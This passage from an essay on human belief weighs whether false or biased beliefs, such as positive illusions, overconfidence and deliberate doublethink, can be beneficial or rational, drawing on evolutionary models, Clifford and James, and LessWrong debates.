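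Millikan also doubts that false beliefs are as beneficial as they seem. People who are too confident about a task succeed at it more often, but they might have done better to put the effort into something that suited them. Extra steroids also improve performance, even though they harm the people who take them. And if people need false beliefs to make them try hard enough, their motivation must be badly designed, and it is unclear why selection didn't improve the motivation instead. Someone who wanted success more, or minded failure less, would try just as hard while seeing their chances accurately.

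The psychologist Gary Marcus offers a rival explanation of positive illusions in *10,000 Just so stories can't all be wrong*. They may be one result of a general habit of working harder to find fault with any conclusion we dislike. Smokers do this with research on smoking, but students also do it with arguments about capital punishment, which have nothing to do with their own health or abilities.

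McKay and Dennett answer that even if so, the benefits of the illusions could help the habit survive. That is possible, but it is a weaker claim than their first one, because it makes the illusions a by-product that happens to help. On Millikan's question about motivation, they fall back on the constraint argument and admit that nobody can settle the question until researchers have assessed the costs involved. Positive illusions therefore remain a candidate, with good evidence that they exist, mixed evidence that they help, and very little evidence that they exist because they help.

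### Overconfidence in contests

A model can at least show when an illusion would help. In 2011 Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published an influential model of contests. Two individuals come across something valuable, and each decides whether to claim it. If only one does, it gets the item without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger gets the item. Each can only roughly judge the other's strength, and claims the item if it believes it is stronger. Overconfident individuals overestimate their own strength.

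In a simplified example with invented numbers, each side loses 10 units in a fight and the prize is worth 40. The challenger is weaker than its rival, but can't tell whether the rival is slightly stronger or much stronger. If the challenger claims the prize, a much stronger rival always claims it too, and the challenger loses 10. A slightly stronger rival overestimates the challenger half the time and stays out, so the challenger gets 40 half the time and loses 10 half the time, for an average gain of 15. If both kinds of rival are equally likely, claiming the prize gains the challenger 2.5 units on average, although it would lose every fight.

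An individual that claims only when it believes itself stronger will miss this gain unless it is overconfident. Overconfidence also helps a strong individual that has overestimated its rival and would otherwise walk away from a fight it could win. Johnson and Fowler found that selection favours overconfidence when prizes are large enough compared with the harm of fighting. In the example, the prize must be worth more than 30 units. At 20, the challenger would lose an average of 2.5 units by claiming. The gain also depends on rivals being cautious. If slightly stronger rivals became so confident that they always claimed, the challenger would lose 10 units every time.

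A challenger with accurate beliefs could make the same gain. It would know that it was weaker, claim the prize anyway because the rival might stay out, and earn the same 2.5 units. Johnson and Fowler's individuals can't do this because the model gives them a fixed rule, which is to claim when

own strength + k > estimated strength of the rival

Johnson and Fowler interpret k as an exaggerated belief about one's own strength. But k could equally be how much weaker than a rival an individual is willing to be and still make a claim. The equation is the same under either interpretation, so the model shows that boldness is advantageous, but not that it requires a false belief. An argument for the false belief again needs an added constraint that rules out a lower threshold for making a claim.

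Real confidence could have an advantage if rivals could tell it from a bluff. An individual that truly believed it would win might then scare off rivals that a calculating one couldn't. Johnson and Fowler's basic model doesn't include this advantage, because confidence in the model doesn't change how strong an individual looks to its rival. Trivers's theory of self-deception is based on the same idea, and both need the same evidence.

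### Clifford and James

Two nineteenth-century essays still frame the argument over whether someone could be right to hold a useful false belief. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who doubts that his old ship, full of emigrants, is safe. He talks himself into sincerely believing that it is, and collects the insurance money when it sinks. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had. Clifford's general rule is that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

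Clifford blames the shipowner for his belief as well as for sending the ship, because someone who is already convinced can't investigate fairly, and a habit of believing too easily spreads to other questions and other people. But he doesn't forbid bold or cautious action, and says that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief. He wouldn't object to a walker who thinks "probably the wind" and still steps back from the rustle.

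In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the philosopher and psychologist William James replied that people have two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors. Someone who believed nothing would make no mistakes but would miss every truth. Clifford's rule treats believing a falsehood as much worse than missing a truth, and James thought this preference was a matter of temperament, which no evidence could prove correct. This is the asymmetry argument applied to belief itself, with both errors judged by their effect on having true beliefs instead of on survival.

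James allowed people to believe what they hope only if the evidence can't decide the question, both answers seem possible to them, a lot depends on it, and they can't avoid choosing. This is a narrower permission than people often suppose, and it doesn't support believing something that the evidence counts against.

James also noticed that some beliefs help make themselves true. In another essay, he imagines a mountain climber who can escape only by a dangerous leap and is more likely to succeed if confident. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a doubtful climber succeeds half the time and a confident one 80% of the time. A climber who becomes confident and puts the chance at 80% is then correct, although the belief went beyond the earlier evidence. But if only complete certainty would raise the chance to 80%, the climber would need a belief 20 points too high, and it might save the climber's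 life. McKay and Dennett allow for cases like this, such as an athlete who may have to believe in winning gold to have any chance of silver.

### Who did the reasoning?

Another way to defend a biased belief is to give an evolutionary reason for it. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014) argue in *Can evolution get us off the hook?* that this defends the wrong thing. Drivers wear seat belts because a belt causes only mild discomfort, whereas a crash without one could kill them. They don't believe they are about to crash, so an alien scientist who diagnosed them with paranoia would be very uncharitable. The drivers have weighed the risks themselves, so they deserve the credit for being rational.

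People may believe that black cats bring bad luck because selection favoured minds that see too many causes, since missing a real cause did more harm than seeing a false one. The harms and benefits follow the same pattern as with the seat belt, but these believers haven't weighed them. Boudry and colleagues use the term "locus shift" for moving the credit from the evolutionary process to the person. We don't call people clever because their immune systems work well. Similarly, some cicadas emerge every 17 years, and because 17 is a prime number, predators with shorter cycles find it hard to keep up with them, but no one thinks that cicadas understand prime numbers.

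Evolutionary success can also differ from a person's own good. Conditions change, so a bias that once protected people may now harm them. Selection also favors traits that help genes spread, whether or not those traits benefit the individuals who carry them. A bee that dies stinging an intruder may help its genes spread by protecting its sisters, but the bee itself doesn't benefit.

Boudry and colleagues also apply this to heuristics. Ball players catch a high ball by running so that its angle in their view stays constant, usually without knowing it. Boudry and colleagues call this neither rational nor irrational, because the players aren't reasoning about it. Someone who knowingly uses a rule, and drops it when there is good evidence that it will fail, deserves credit. A gambler who has taken a statistics course and inspected the roulette wheel, and still thinks that black is due, is reasoning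 badly, even if expecting such patterns is sensible outside casinos.

The main argument is convincing, and it applies to any benefit, whether or not evolution is involved. If a billionaire paid someone to believe that the Moon was hollow, the money would be a good reason to want the belief, but it would not be evidence that the Moon is hollow. The requirement that people understand why their rules work is more doubtful. Few people could explain why their memory is reliable, yet it seems reasonable for them to trust it.

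### Excuses and good advice

Two weaker defences avoid the locus shift. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti argues that some irrational beliefs are "epistemically innocent". The idea comes from law, where someone who breaks a rule may have an acceptable defence. To qualify, a belief must significantly benefit the person's knowledge, and a less faulty belief with the same benefit must not have been available at the time. B.X.'s delusion might qualify, because if it kept him from a severe depression in which he would have stopped talking to people and taking in information, it may have helped him learn more than the truth would have.

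Bortolotti does not claim that such a belief is rational, so calling it innocent is compatible with what Boudry and colleagues say. The second condition is the difficult one, because to apply it to B.X. we would need to know that he couldn't have coped with only a milder hope, such as that he might one day find someone else. Sullivan-Bissett (2025), in *Irrationality*, also raises the possibility that some beliefs classed as delusional or self-deceived are appropriate responses to the evidence a person has, in which case they would not need an excuse.

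The other defence applies to heuristics. Karlan imagines an ideal adviser who knows everything about you, including your limits, and wants you to reach the most accurate conclusions you can. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a complex method is right 85% of the time for a perfect reasoner but only 65% of the time for you, because you lose track. A simple rule is right 75% of the time when you use it. The adviser would tell you to use the simple rule, even though the adviser would never need it.

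Doing your best isn't always an achievement. Someone who can't tell petrol from gin may do their best to serve a safe drink and still poison the guest, which gives them an excuse but nothing to be proud of. Karlan thinks good heuristics are different because they are also fairly accurate. This makes it rational to use a rule that sometimes leads to false beliefs, but not to keep one of those beliefs after learning that it's false. An adviser who cares only about accuracy wouldn't recommend a comforting illusion.

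### Choosing to be wrong

Someone might accept all this and still decide that a false belief would make them happier or more successful. Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning well, have argued for years over whether anyone can sensibly make that choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, argues in *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* that nobody can. To judge whether a bias is worth having, you first need to know accurately how it will affect you. By then you know the truth, and you can't simply forget it. If you choose without knowing the effects, you are taking a risk you can't assess.

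Yudkowsky gives the example of a happily overconfident driver who doesn't wear a seat belt. Suppose that feeling carefree is worth 10 units a year, and a serious crash does 100,000 units of harm. The illusion is then worth having only if it raises the yearly risk of a serious crash by less than 1 in 10,000. A driver who judges risk accurately can do this calculation, but the overconfident driver will put the extra risk near zero and approve of the illusion whatever the real risk is.

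*In Defence of False Beliefs* makes the opposing case by distinguishing two kinds of value. A belief's decision value, like the value of information, is how much it improves its holder's choices. Its intrinsic value is the happiness it gives its holder directly. If a false belief makes its holder's decisions 2 units worse but makes the holder 5 units happier, the holder gains 3 units overall. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't account for how it feels to know something.

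The post illustrates this with Gina, who believes that a kindly being called Galactus looks after her, and Lucius, who doesn't. They work equally hard, make nearly the same decisions and die in the same taxi crash, but Gina has been happier. One critic replied that anyone could invent a miserable Gina and a cheerful Lucius. That is true, and the story can't show how often such beliefs help. It shows only that they logically can, as long as they don't influence decisions.

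The defenders' better reply is that people don't have to choose their false beliefs themselves. A commenter pointed out that evolution could have given people false beliefs that tend to help them. Similarly, a doctor can know that a treatment is a placebo while the patient doesn't. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works against choosing an illusion for yourself, but it doesn't show that useful illusions can't exist.

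It might also be enough to know that people who hold a certain belief usually do better, without knowing whether it is true. A patient could learn that optimists recover faster and avoid the survival statistics, though avoiding them isn't yet adopting a false belief. Another commenter objected that it is very hard to tell which beliefs cause success, because successful people believe many strange things. The research on hope and cancer supports this objection. If large, long-running studies can't establish that an illusion helps, one person is unlikely to establish it by looking at their own life.

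*Don't Believe Wrong Things* adds that this kind of trade can weaken the ability to judge the next one. It gives the example of offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less opposed to murder. He might accept, but he would then be slightly less peaceful and more willing to take a second pill, and so on. It also suggests that people can often get the benefits they want from a belief without holding it. A friend of the author is secretly an atheist in an Orthodox Jewish community and enjoys the company and the cheap rent. That isn't open to everyone, since some people find it very hard to live a lie, and in some places the truth is dangerous to admit.

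Some members of the forum tried to believe false things on purpose. *Dark Arts of Rationality* recommended this as a way to get more done. The author later added a note to the post disowning it and saying that people can get all the same benefits without giving up any accuracy.

The most detailed case is in *a dialogue on doublethink*, whose author used to be late for everything. Knowing that people underestimate how long things take hadn't helped. The author then somehow learned to look at a deadline, remember an earlier one and forget the real one. The author would remember a 2:30 flight as a 2:00 flight, and was late only when something went badly wrong. This is one person's report, but it is the kind of case defenders need, because the obvious alternative, knowing the right time and leaving early, had already failed.

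The trick nearly made the author walk out of some meetings before they were due to start, because the other person seemed not to be coming. For important occasions, the author began scheduling messages for the false starting time, as reminders that ten minutes were left. The false belief was safe to use only because the author had written down the true one. The author later gave up such tricks, after deciding that tolerating a few convenient falsehoods made the harmful ones harder to notice.
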